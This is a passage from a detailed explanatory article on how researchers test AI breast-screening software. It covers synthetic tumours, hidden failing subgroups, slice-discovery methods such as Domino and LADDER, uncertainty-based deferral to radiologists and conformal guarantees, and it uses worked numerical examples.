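The system flags 60 fewer mammograms after the cancers are edited out. The placebo edit alone removes eight flags, so removing the cancers accounts for about 52 of the 60. Without the placebo edit, the researchers would attribute all 60 to removing the cancers. The system still flags 20 of the mammograms, perhaps because of something else in the breast or because the edit left part of the cancer behind.

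A system may also pass a test because the artificial images don't include the appearance that would make it fail. VICTRE used one mass and one cluster of calcifications. It left out architectural distortions and asymmetries, which made up 15% of the lesions in the human trial.

Generative models are least reliable for the cases that archives lack most. If an archive has only a few examples of a rare cancer, a model trained on it has little information about the other forms that cancer can take. *An evidence informed framework for artificial intelligence in rare breast cancers* warns that generative models may reproduce the characteristics of a scanner instead of the biology of the disease. A physical simulation doesn't need example images, but somebody has to know enough about the cancer's structure to program it.

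### Can a radiologist tell the difference?

Researchers usually check realism by asking radiologists to judge the images. For *MAM-E*, a radiologist with 30 years of experience tried to tell generated mammograms from real ones and did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.49. The researchers did not ask a radiologist to check the lesions their software inserted.

In *High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms* (2022), how easily readers could recognise artificial images depended on the model and the view. One model's images from above were hard to recognise as artificial (an average AUC of 0.615), while another's side views were much easier to recognise (0.954). Common faults included small dark spots, distorted nipples and missing glandular tissue behind the nipple.

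One radiologist rated the realism of 70 of the edited mammograms from Garcia and colleagues and 30 real ones, without knowing which were which. The edited ones scored slightly lower. In a separate assessment, six radiologists found larger edits less convincing than smaller ones. A test that used these images to compare large and small tumours would therefore mix the effect of tumour size with the effect of edit quality.

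Reader studies can expose obvious faults, but they can't establish that an image is realistic enough for software. Changes in image processing that people can't see have altered an AI system's results, according to the British survey of mammography machines. Statistical measures of similarity also have limits. *Beyond Fidelity* (2026), which presents a set of these measures, states that its analysis does not establish that the images are suitable for any particular clinical task.

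### Known trends and rankings

Researchers can also check whether a system shows the same patterns on artificial images as on real ones. Sizikova and colleagues trained a network on 410 real mammograms and tested it on M-SYNTH. It performed worse than the network trained on simulated images, but both did better with larger and denser masses. The lower AUCs suggest that some errors came from the difference between real and simulated images, so the miss rate on M-SYNTH does not reliably predict the miss rate in patients.

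The matching trends are some reassurance, but this test is easy to pass, because almost any simulation in which small, faint masses blend into dense tissue would make them harder to find. It would be more convincing if a simulation predicted an unexpected weakness and researchers then found it in patients.

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, compared artificial and real results more directly. They trained nine networks to grade breast density on images from one type of scanner. They then used a generative model to make images look as if they came from three other scanners, and compared the resulting change in AUC with the change on real images from those scanners.

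The artificial images predicted the direction of the change in 96% of the 27 comparisons. But accuracy generally fell on the other scanners, so someone who predicted a fall every time would also have been right most of the time. The size of the change is a harder test. The table gives the average error in the predicted change in AUC, and compares it with the best of five simple alterations, such as changing the contrast or blurring the image:

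| Real scanner | Generated images | Best simple alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Senographe 2000D | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Lorad Selenia | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Clearview CSm | 0.003 | 0.013 |

The generated images were clearly better for one scanner, about the same for another and slightly worse for the third. They also underestimated the drop on the Senographe.

The researchers also checked whether the artificial images put the 27 results in the right order, from the largest drop to the smallest. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.53, which means about three-quarters of the pairs were in the right order. However, these pairs mix different networks with different scanners. The method might identify the hardest scanner without identifying the best network for it, which is what a clinic choosing between products would need to know.

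The generative model needs images from the new scanner but not their diagnoses, so a clinic could collect the images within weeks, without waiting for cancers to appear. But these networks graded density, which is visible across the whole breast. The method may not work as well for cancer, where a few specks may determine the score.

### What a failure on an artificial image means

If a system misses an artificial tumour, we can be certain only that it gave that image a low score. If it finds the same tumour in an otherwise identical image with less dense tissue, and placebo edits don't change the score, density is a likely cause of the miss. Whether the system misses similar tumours in real women is still untested. The test also can't show how many women are affected, because the researchers decided how many images of each kind to make.

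Even so, a specific hypothesis makes a small number of real cases much more useful. Suppose a system misses 15% of cancers overall but 60% of artificial tumours next to a surgical scar, and that 1% of women have such a scar. As calculated earlier, 100,000 examinations would include about seven cancers in these women. The system would miss four or more of the seven only about 1% of the time if the scars made no difference, but 71% of the time if the true miss rate were 60%. Four misses would be strong evidence of a real weakness, as long as the researchers had chosen this group before they looked at the results.

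Seven cancers are still too few to confirm a smaller problem. If the true miss rate next to scars were 30%, twice the average, the system would miss four or more of the seven only 13% of the time. The researchers would need more real cases. They could look for them in other hospitals' archives now that they knew what to search for.

A good result on artificial images is harder to interpret. *Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging* (2024) argues that images for testing need stricter checks than images for training, because performance estimates are accurate only if the test images represent the intended patients. A system could find every simulated tumour next to a scar and still miss real ones, if real scars vary in ways that the simulation leaves out.

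## Can failing groups be found that nobody has thought to name?

Researchers simulate tumours next to surgical scars only if somebody suspects that scars cause trouble, and subgroup tables include density or age only if somebody decides they belong there. A system may also fail on mammograms that share a feature no database records and no researcher has considered.

### One label, several diseases

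Developers usually label mammograms as "cancer" or "no cancer", but the cancers include spiculated masses, clusters of tiny specks and slight distortions of the tissue, which look quite different from each other. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term hidden stratification for the problem of data containing distinct subsets that the labels do not separate. A good average can hide poor results in one of these subsets. Brown-Mulry and colleagues needed the pathology results to see that the software at Emory missed far more non-invasive cancers than invasive ones.

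Hip fractures show how small a failing subset can be. A network found 98.1% of 643 fractures on pelvic X-rays, but only 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle. It missed about 12 fractures, about four of them subtle, so the subtle 6% of fractures accounted for roughly a third of the misses. Doctors would probably want the most help with these fractures.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected weak results in subsets that are rare, have subtle signs or are often mislabeled. They also expected weak results in subsets where a shortcut that works for most cases fails.

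### Lists, audits and searches

One response is to list the subtypes in advance and have experts label every test case, as the radiologist did for the hip fractures. A professional body could standardise the list, so that every developer reports results for the same subtypes. But the list covers only the failures people thought of, the labelling takes a lot of expert time, and a new treatment that changes how images look can make the list outdated.

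In an error audit, an expert instead looks through the system's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist did this for a network that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays, and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert as treatment. A radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall AUC was still 0.87. The network had apparently learned to recognise the treatment, and it did worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

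Labelling the whole test set was essential to this audit, because a feature common among the misses may be just as common among the cases the network got right. Audits also depend on what the auditor can recognise. When radiologists reviewed the seven cancers that an early version of Transpara had scored low, they found no explanation. A rare subset may contribute only one or two errors, too few for anyone to notice a pattern.

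A computer can also search for the subsets. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means, a standard method that sorts cases into a chosen number of clusters so that each case lies close to the centre of its own cluster. They measured closeness by the values in one of the network's last layers. Of the pneumothorax cases in the cluster with many errors, 17% had a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few. Someone looking at the two clusters would probably have noticed the difference.

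The same method failed on X-rays of bones and joints. The network was much worse at detecting degenerative joint disease (an AUC of 0.76) than abnormalities overall (0.91), but the clusters did not separate these cases well. The disease was present in 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one.

### Several features at once

Even when researchers have recorded the right features, comparing error rates by one feature at a time can mislead. Suppose a system flags 10% of healthy women with fatty breasts and 20% of those with dense breasts, whatever their age. If 60% of younger women and 20% of older women have dense breasts, the system will flag 16% of healthy younger women and 12% of healthy older ones. A comparison by age alone would suggest that age affects the system's errors, although the gap comes entirely from density.

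Logistic regression separates such effects by estimating them together. It models the probability *p* of an error with the equation log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …, where each *x* is a feature, such as density, and each *b* is its effect with the other features held constant. Here *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of an error, and *e*ᵇ is the odds ratio for that feature.

Zhang, Brown-Mulry and colleagues (2023), in *Multivariate Analysis on Performance Gaps of Artificial Intelligence Models in Screening Mammography*, applied this to a network that they had trained to sort small patches of mammograms into normal and abnormal. The abnormal patches were areas that radiologists at Emory had marked for further tests. The network was right about 92.6% of 13,390 test patches. These associations remained significant after adjustment:

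| Feature | Type of error | Odds ratio | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural distortion | Miss | 2.6 | below 0.001 |
| Mass | Miss | 0.60 | 0.010 |
| Benign biopsy, compared with no biopsy | Miss | 0.57 | 0.011 |
| Asymmetry | Miss | 0.75 | 0.040 |
| Race other than Black or White, compared with White | Miss | 0.75 | 0.050 |
| Density C, compared with A | False positive | 2.4 | below 0.001 |
| Density D, compared with A | False positive | 3.9 | below 0.001 |

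Age had no significant link with either kind of error, and neither did being Black rather than White. Breast density had no clear link with misses.

The network missed about 19% of architectural distortions, compared with 7% of all abnormal patches, which is a large difference in practice. The article also gives a risk ratio of 1.04 for distortions, which would mean hardly any extra risk. That doesn't fit these miss rates, so the odds ratio is the better guide.

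Before adjustment, nearly every subgroup had differed significantly from its comparison group. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the features were confounded with each other, but their choice of test probably explains part of the change. For the unadjusted comparisons, they drew 200 random samples from the test set and compared the 200 results for each group. With enough samples, this makes even a trivial difference look significant. The test also showed no significant difference in misses for distortions (*p* = 0.58), although the gap was plainly large.

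Only 118 of the study's 6,142 abnormal patches showed cancer, so the results mainly describe which suspicious-looking areas a research network misses. Regression is also limited to the features in the records, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically relevant failures do not always follow the recorded categories.

### From images to clusters

Slice discovery methods search for failing groups without a list of features. They need images with known outcomes that were not used to train the system, because networks fit their training images almost perfectly and make too few errors on them for the search (*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, 2025).

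*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a method with three steps. The first converts each image into a vector, a list of numbers that gives the image's position in a space with many dimensions. The network that produces the vectors was trained on pairs of images and captions, so it places images close to others with similar content and to the words that describe them.

The method then groups the cases using their vectors, their true labels and the system's predictions. A case fits a cluster well if its vector lies near the centre and if its label and prediction are common there. A setting, γ, determines how much the labels and predictions count. At zero, the method groups images by appearance alone. At higher values, it favours clusters in which the system makes the same kind of mistake. An invented example with 400 cancers might come out like this:

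| Cluster | Cancers | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 12 | 8% |
| 2 | 120 | 14 | 12% |
| 3 | 90 | 12 | 13% |
| 4 | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| Total | 400 | 60 | 15% |

In the last step, the method looks for words that describe cluster 4. It takes the average vector of the cluster, subtracts the average vector of all the cancers, and picks the phrase whose own vector best matches the difference. Suppose the vectors have only two numbers. The cluster average is (0.8, 0.6) and the average for all cancers is (0.7, 0.1), so the difference is (0.1, 0.5). If "mass" has the vector (0.9, 0.1) and "surgical scar" has (0.2, 0.9), their match scores are:

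- mass: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.14
- surgical scar: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.47

The method would choose "surgical scar". Without the subtraction, "mass" would win by 0.78 to 0.70, because masses are common among cancers in general.

To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tests in which they already knew the failing group. They created the group by making a subtype rare in the training data, tying it to a shortcut, or mislabeling many of its cases. The data were everyday photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, not mammograms. Domino identified the known group in 36% of the tests, and earlier methods in no more than 23%. On the photographs, its first choice of words named the group correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of failure.

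The choice of vectors mattered a lot. On photographs, vectors from a general-purpose network usually worked much better than the internal values of the classifier under test. The classifier's own values were competitive mainly when it had learned a shortcut, presumably because a network that relies on a shortcut has to represent it somewhere. This may be why k-means found the chest drains but not the joint disease.

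Domino needs only the system's predictions, so a hospital could use it to examine a commercial product on its own archive of mammograms.

### A search on mammograms

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) tested a related method on two public collections of mammograms. One, from a competition of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), covers 11,913 women, 486 of them with cancer. The other, VinDr, has 5,000 examinations from Vietnam, which count as abnormal if a radiologist rated them suspicious, whether or not a biopsy found cancer.

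LADDER converts the classifier's internal values into vectors that can be compared with text. It subtracts the average vector of the missed cancers from that of the detected ones, and the difference represents what the detected cancers have and the missed ones lack. It then retrieves the 100 sentences that best match this difference and gives them to a large language model, GPT-4o, which suggests features that might explain the errors. LADDER checks each suggestion by scoring how well every image matches the feature and comparing the classifier's accuracy on images with and without it.

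The classifier was known to do worse on cancers without calcifications. On the RSNA images, the suggestions closest to this weakness were scattered calcifications, calcifications in blood vessels and findings in both breasts. Lunit's software at Emory did worse on cancers with calcifications, so the classifier's weakness is specific to that network rather than common to deep learning in general.

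The researchers then tried to correct the classifier. For each suggested feature, they retrained only the last layer on a balanced set of images with and without that feature. They classified each new mammogram using the version whose feature it matched most closely.

| | RSNA | VinDr |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity without calcifications, before correction | 69.8% | 45.6% |
| Sensitivity without calcifications, after correction | 76.4% | 82.5% |
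| AUC for all cases, before correction | 0.865 | 0.869 |
| AUC for all cases, after correction | 0.853 | 0.862 |

Correction clearly raised sensitivity in the weak group, especially on VinDr, but the overall AUC fell slightly. Part of the gain may have come from flagging more images, so a fairer comparison would keep specificity the same before and after. The RSNA result also rests on few cases. The test set held a tenth of the women, which would include about 49 with cancer, so a gain of 6.6 percentage points represents only a handful of women.

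More importantly, the method did not have to discover anything unexpected, because Ghosh and colleagues had named calcifications as the likely shortcut before the search. The sentences came from templates, written with a radiologist, about findings such as masses, calcifications, density and skin thickening. A weakness related to biopsy clips or low exposure could have appeared in the results only if it happened to coincide with one of those findings.

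They also gave the language model a table of recorded details for correctly classified cancers. This revealed a 19.5-point gap in accuracy between women aged 70 or over and younger women, and a 10-point gap between two image formats, one showing low pixel values as white and the other as black. The format gap is more surprising. The format itself might confuse the classifier, or it might reflect a difference between clinics or machines.

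### Ten false discoveries

The more groups a search covers, the more false leads it produces. If researchers compare miss rates in 200 candidate groups at the usual 5% significance level, and the system performs equally well in all of them, about 10 groups (200 × 0.05) will still look significantly different.

Now suppose that five of the groups are real weaknesses, and the study has an 80% chance of detecting each one. It will find about four of them, along with about ten false ones from the other 195. The researchers will have about 14 discoveries and no way of knowing which are real.

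Researchers could use a stricter test, such as the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 200 comparisons, each group's result would need a *p*-value no higher than 0.05/200 = 0.00025. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%, but the study would need about 2.6 times as many cancers to have the same 80% chance of detecting a real weakness. Zhang and colleagues made 22 adjusted comparisons, which gives a limit of about 0.0023. Only the results for architectural distortion and the two density grades would meet it. Studies of other systems had also linked dense breasts to false positives, which further supports the density result.

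Automated searches can also find clusters whose high error rates are due to chance. Domino uses the system's errors to form its clusters, so a cluster with many errors is partly a product of the method. In the invented example, the system missed 22 of the 40 cancers in cluster 4. If the cluster arose by chance, the system would miss only about six of the next 40 cancers with the same description, because its overall miss rate is 15%.

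The remedy is to confirm the result on held-out data, meaning cases that played no part in the search. The researchers split the archive in two by patient, so that images of the same woman never appear in both parts. They search one part, write down an exact rule for each suspicious group, and apply the rules to the other part. The rules must not depend on whether the system missed the cancer, or the test would be circular. If the held-out part also gives an 80% chance of detecting a real weakness, the 200 groups would turn out roughly like this:

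| | Groups | Significant in the search | Confirmed on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real weakness | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| No real difference | 195 | 10 | 0 or 1 |

Most of the confirmed groups are now real, but each part of the data has fewer cancers. If researchers split the million Norwegian examinations in half, a group with 1% of the cancers would have only about 39 in each half. Both halves also come from the same clinics and machines, so a weakness confirmed there may not exist elsewhere. A second hospital's archive would be a better test.

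### Outside the search

All these methods need errors that somebody has already identified. Missed cancers can take years to discover, so a clinic can't learn much from them about a machine it installed last month. The clinic can collect false positives much faster.

A search also can't find a group that is absent from the archive. If a hospital has never used a certain scanner, or left women with breast implants out of its archive, no clustering method will discover that the system fails on their mammograms or on images from that scanner.

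Even when the cases are in the archive, the vectors may not separate them. If the network that produces the vectors does not respond to faint calcifications, cancers with and without them will have similar vectors. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a general reason: training encourages networks to ignore variation that is irrelevant to the label, such as small differences in how a machine took the picture. Those differences may still cause errors, even though they leave little trace in the vectors.

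Searches that count errors by whole image would also miss cases where the system marks the wrong place. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that even methods designed for individual objects still tend to count errors by whole image, and that the usual benchmarks are simple classification tasks. If a radiologist has outlined each cancer, a mammography search could avoid this problem by counting a cancer as found only when the mark is in the right place.

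Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a search like theirs can give developers a false sense of security. In tests where a failing group was known to exist, Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the groups, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a system has no failing group.

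## Can the system say when it is likely to be wrong?

Past errors can show which groups of women a system tends to fail, but a clinic needs to know which individual results are likely to be wrong. If software could attach a warning to those results, radiologists could read those examinations and leave the rest to the software. Researchers usually base such a warning on one of three signals, each of which catches different errors: a middling score, an unstable score, or an image unlike those used in training.

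### Middling, unstable or unfamiliar

If a network expresses its risk score as a probability of cancer, *p*, the entropy of the score, −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), measures how close *p* is to 0.5. Entropy is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1 and rises to a maximum of 1 when *p* is 0.5. A score near 0.5 often comes from a finding that looks partly like cancer and partly like something harmless, such as an oval lump with one blurred edge.

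Any score, middling or not, can also be unstable. Researchers measure this by training an ensemble of networks from different random starting values and comparing their scores for the same image. Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computation, runs a single network on the image many times, with a different random part of the network switched off each time. Wide disagreement among the scores suggests that the training data did not determine how to score this kind of image.

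A program can recognise an unfamiliar image by comparing the network's internal values for that image with those for the training images. The Mahalanobis distance measures the difference in units of the usual spread. Suppose the training images average 5 on each of two internal values, with a spread of 2 on the first and 0.5 on the second. Images at (8, 5) and (5, 8) are both three points from the average, but the first is 1.5 spreads away and the second is six, so only the second is unusual.

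Four invented women, all with cancer, show how the signals differ:

| Woman | Scores from ten networks | Entropy of the average score | Standard deviation | Distance from the training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | Ordinary |
| B | Five of 0.05, five of 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.45 | Ordinary |
| C | All 0.03 | 0.19 | 0 | Large |
| D | All 0.03 | 0.19 | 0 | Ordinary |

Woman A has an ambiguous lump. More networks would not help her, but an ultrasound might. Woman B has a rare kind of tumour for which the networks learned different rules. Entropy alone can't distinguish her from woman A. Woman C has breast implants, which were absent from the training images, and only the distance gives a warning. Woman D has a faint cancer in an ordinary-looking breast, and none of the signals gives a warning.

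In screening, entropy can also be low for borderline cases, because it peaks at a score of 0.5 and the threshold for flagging an image may be much lower. A score of 0.04 has an entropy of only 0.24, but if the threshold is 0.05, a tiny change in the image could cause it to be flagged.

### Deciding only when certain

Sarah Verboom and her colleagues, who also tested AI on degraded mammograms, built a reading strategy around such a measure and published it in *Radiology* in August 2025. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), their data covered 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018, with 332 screen-detected and 34 interval cancers. Two radiologists had read every examination.

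*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* describes a noncommercial model that finds suspicious regions, classifies each one, and combines the results into an examination score from 1 to 100. The researchers compared eight measures of the model's uncertainty. They calculated some from repeated dropout runs and others directly from the probability, either for the most suspicious region or for all regions.

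The strategy has one threshold for uncertainty and one for the score. If the uncertainty is above its threshold, two radiologists read the examination, whatever its score. If the uncertainty is below its threshold, the prediction counts as certain, and the score alone decides whether the woman is recalled. The researchers used half of the women to find thresholds that sent as few examinations as possible to radiologists without lowering cancer detection or raising recalls. They then tested these thresholds on the other half.

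Three of the eight measures produced a workable split. The best was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region:

| | Double reading | Software decides only when certain | Software decides always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% | None |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 23.9 | 23.6 | 52.8 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.7 | 6.6 | Similar |

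Radiologists would have had 38% fewer examinations to read, with practically the same recall and detection rates. The model was also more accurate when it was certain, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.87 for uncertain cases. Among the certain cases, its sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for double reading at the same specificity.

The best-performing measure, the entropy of the average score, is a form of the middling score because it depends only on that average. It does not use how much the scores varied between dropout runs. In *Uncertainty Metrics in AI-Assisted Mammograms Screenings* (2025), Verboom told AJMC that the researchers had expected a better estimate from including every suspicious region, but the most suspicious one was enough.

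A more familiar scheme, in which the software only dismisses examinations with low scores and radiologists read the rest, did far worse. Radiologists had to read 91.1% of examinations to keep detection and recall rates similar to those of double reading. One possible reason is that this scheme can't make up for any cancer it dismisses, whereas software that also recalls women can compensate by finding cancers that radiologists missed.

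The drawback is that the software alone would have made 19% of the recalls, or about 4.5 per 1,000 women screened, and many women want at least one radiologist to look at their mammogram. According to AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammography, Practical Applications*, the researchers suggest that the software could decide alone only when its prediction is certain and the score is low. Radiologists would then also read the examinations that the software flagged for recall.

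### The cancers missed with certainty

The strategy would have missed one screen-detected cancer because it classed a wrong prediction as certain. The woman was 52 and had calcifications from an in situ cancer. One radiologist had read her mammogram as normal, the other had found it suspicious, and arbitration led to a recall. The software gave her a score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57. Two women with invasive cancers had scores of 40 and 44, also too low for a recall, but their uncertainties were 0.86 and 0.98, so radiologists would have read their examinations.

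That count of one leaves out interval cancers. Of every 10,000 examinations with a prediction classed as certain, about 98 were of women with cancer. At the sensitivities above, the model would miss about 14 of these cancers, and double reading would miss about 11.

The uncertain examinations came more often from younger women and those with dense breasts. Age at diagnosis, tumour size and cancer type did not clearly differ between the uncertain and certain groups. Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that the lack of a difference in cancer types was very surprising. However, the study was too small to rule out such a difference. The test half had roughly 180 cancers, so a type that makes up about half of all cancers would have had to be around 15 percentage points more common in one group for the difference to be clear.

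The model was also weaker than current commercial systems. It found only about 62% of cancers at the specificity of double reading. A better model might make confident predictions more often, but its confident errors might also be different. All the images came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines.

The measure covers only the classification step. If the software never marks the region with the cancer, the uncertainty score is calculated from some other part of the breast and may be low. The study didn't measure reading time. Radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations with high model uncertainty, so those probably take longer than average to read, and reading time may fall by less than 38%.

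### Learning when to hand over

Other researchers have trained programs to learn from past cases when to hand over to a person. An early example for mammography is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Google DeepMind (2023) presented with Google Research. It learns the range of an existing AI system's scores within which clinicians should decide. In one hypothetical scenario, it reduced false positives on a large set of British mammograms by 25%.

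Learned deferral can also be part of the network's training. The developers give the network a third possible answer, "defer", alongside "cancer" and "no cancer", and set a penalty for using it. The higher the penalty, the more likely a wrong answer must be before the network defers.

*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two learned deferral methods with five uncertainty measures on photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. A good method hands over the images the network would get wrong, so accuracy on the remaining images should rise as it hands over more. With learned deferral, accuracy rose at first, then fell once one method handed over more than about 15% of the images and the other more than about 40%. Small changes in the penalty for handing over an image also caused large jumps in the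 number handed over.

One of the two had learned a shortcut. It mostly handed over images with glaucoma, including those that the network would have classified correctly. In breast screening, the same shortcut would send many cancers to radiologists without improving accuracy on the remaining images, and it would leave some of the harder cases with the software.

Three of the uncertainty measures worked as intended, including the simplest, which uses only the score's distance from 0.5, but Monte Carlo dropout did not. When the researchers added noise to the photographs, only two measures still worked well, and one of these gave values so small that setting a threshold would be impractical. None of the networks acceptably classified photographs from a camera that was absent from the training data, so the researchers could not compare the uncertainty measures on those photographs.

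An earlier benchmark, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), also found that none of the advanced methods it tested consistently outperformed the network's own probability across many kinds of medical image. On every dataset, the methods separated wrong from right classifications with an AUC above 0.75. This means that if one wrong and one right classification are picked at random, the wrong one has the lower confidence more than three-quarters of the time. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and Klein, 2022) found a similar result with a broader set of image tasks.

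Handing over a difficult case helps only if the radiologist does better on it. If radiologists and software struggle with the same mammograms, as Verboom found, the gain is smaller than their separate error rates suggest. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) makes this point with American mammograms. Its predictions for radiologists and AI working together changed when it accounted for the correlation between the two. Even so, software that was less accurate than the radiologists (an AUC of 0.789 against 0.847) could improve their sensitivity at some false-positive rates by ruling out examinations.

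### A knee among the chest X-rays

Networks can give a confident score to an image unrelated to their task. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022) tested ways of keeping such images from reaching a chest X-ray classifier. Without an added check, the classifier could not reject them at all (an AUC of 0.5). A method based on the size of the classifier's outputs reached an AUC of 0.726, and one based on the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.982.

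*Analysis of Invasive Breast Cancer in Mammograms* (2025) describes a similar filter for mammograms. It measures the angle between the vector of a new image and those of known mammograms, and rejects the image if they are too different. Filters like these could catch a wrongly labelled file or a scan of another body part before the software scores it.

*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) compared popular methods for detecting images unlike the training data, using chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides. The methods detected some kinds of unfamiliar image but missed those that closely resembled the training data. Changes in a mammography machine's software can produce such images, which look normal to a radiologist but still shift the system's scores.

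The network can also score an unfamiliar image correctly. A mammogram with an unusual marker in the corner may differ greatly from the training images and still be easy to score. A filter that sends every such image to a radiologist adds work without preventing many errors.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Unlike the measures described so far, conformal prediction gives a guarantee about how many errors will go undetected. It works with any network and requires only that future cases resemble the calibration cases, a set of past cases with known outcomes.

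Suppose a programme has 999 calibration examinations that played no part in training. For each, it calculates a misfit, which is one minus the probability that the software gave to the correct answer. A woman with cancer whose score was 0.70 has a misfit of 0.30. The programme sorts the 999 misfits from smallest to largest and takes the 950th, say 0.60. For a new examination, it keeps every answer with a misfit of 0.60 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.40:

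| Probability of cancer | Answers kept | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | No cancer | The software decides |
| 0.45 | Both | Radiologists read the examination |
| 0.85 | Cancer | The software flags the examination |

The correct answer will be among those kept at least 95% of the time. If the new examination is just like the others, its misfit is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 950 in 1,000 chance of being among the first 950. This is true however good or bad the network is, but a poor network keeps both answers more often.

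This guarantee is nearly useless in screening as it stands. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, so a system that always answered "no cancer" would be right more than 99% of the time and miss every tumour. If the system is instead calibrated only on women with cancer, then on average at most 5% of cancers will get the single answer "no cancer". This requires at least 19 cancers in the calibration set, or 99 for a limit of 1%.

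### Five per cent on average

A limit of 5% for all cancers together says nothing about how the errors are distributed. Suppose a tenth of the women with cancer have tumours that the software handles badly:

| Women with cancer | Number | Wrongly classed as normal | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most women | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Women with the difficult tumours | 100 | 32 | 32% |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

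The guarantee holds exactly, but women in the smaller group are 16 times as likely to get a wrong result and account for 32 of the 50 errors.

Clinics can calibrate the system separately for a group they can recognise before anyone reads the mammogram, for example by breast density or past surgery. They can't do this for a group nobody has thought of. Calibration requires 19 cancers from the group. For a condition that affects 1% of women, collecting them would take about 270,000 examinations, at the earlier rate of seven such cancers per 100,000 examinations.

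Ideally, the limit of 5% would hold for every individual woman. A theorem in statistics shows that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. No two mammograms are identical, so the calibration cases never include an image exactly like a given woman's. Unless we assume that similar images tend to have similar outcomes, the data cannot rule out that women with exactly her image have cancer.

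A method whose guarantee held for any possible data would have to include "cancer" in its answer at least 95% of the time for practically every image, and by the same argument "no cancer" at least 95% of the time. It would therefore give both answers at least 90% of the time, and radiologists would have to read nearly all the images.

It is reasonable to assume that similar images have similar outcomes, but whether they do depends on how "similar" is defined. Two mammograms may differ only in a few specks of calcium, which may be a sign of cancer.

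Even the average guarantee may not hold when the images change. After an upgrade like the one in Scotland, the calibration cases no longer resemble the new ones, so the programme has to collect new cancer cases for calibration.

### A certificate for unread examinations

In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) use a related statistical bound for examinations that a system would dismiss without a radiologist reading them. They trained a network to keep cancers away from the threshold for dismissal, and recalculated that threshold after every pass through the training images. They then calculated the highest cancer rate among the dismissed examinations that was consistent with the results at 99% confidence.

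The network dismissed about 947 (19.7%) of 4,797 examinations from Newfoundland and Labrador. The bound was 0.70%, which corresponds to one cancer among the 947. With the same kind of training but a fixed threshold, the network dismissed 15.5%, and the bound was 0.89%.

A cancer rate of at most 0.70% among dismissed examinations is reassuring in this dataset, where 2.5% of examinations had cancer. In ordinary Norwegian screening, about 0.8% of women have cancer, so a programme with the same upper limit could conclude little more than that the dismissed women were no more likely than average to have it. To show with 99% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a programme would need about 4,600 dismissed examinations with no cancers among them.

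The network was also much less accurate than commercial products, with an AUC of 0.72. When the researchers trained it on American and Australian mammograms and applied it in Canada, they first chose a new threshold from Canadian cases. Shafie and colleagues state that their certificate does not guarantee future clinical safety. It limits the cancer rate in the dismissed group but gives no information about which of those women have cancer.

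### Errors without a warning

Woman D in the first table is an example of the errors that are hardest to prevent. Her score is low, all ten networks agree, and her image resembles the training images. A system that has learned nothing about her kind of cancer has no basis for giving her a middling score, because to the network her mammogram resembles thousands of normal ones.

Training more networks may not help, because they tend to learn the same shortcuts from the same images. If the training images include cancers that radiologists missed, and those images are labeled "no cancer", every network learns to give such images low scores. Their agreement then reflects their shared data and is not independent confirmation.

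In the million Norwegian examinations that Hovda and colleagues studied, the half with the lowest scores included only 21 cancers that radiologists had found. To find those 21, radiologists would have to read all of those roughly 500,000 examinations, about 24,000 for each cancer. An uncertainty threshold cannot pick out these women if their scores look like everyone else's.

Such errors matter more as software makes decisions on its own. In September 2026, Vara announced CE certification for autonomous AI in breast screening, according to the title of a press release cited in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026).

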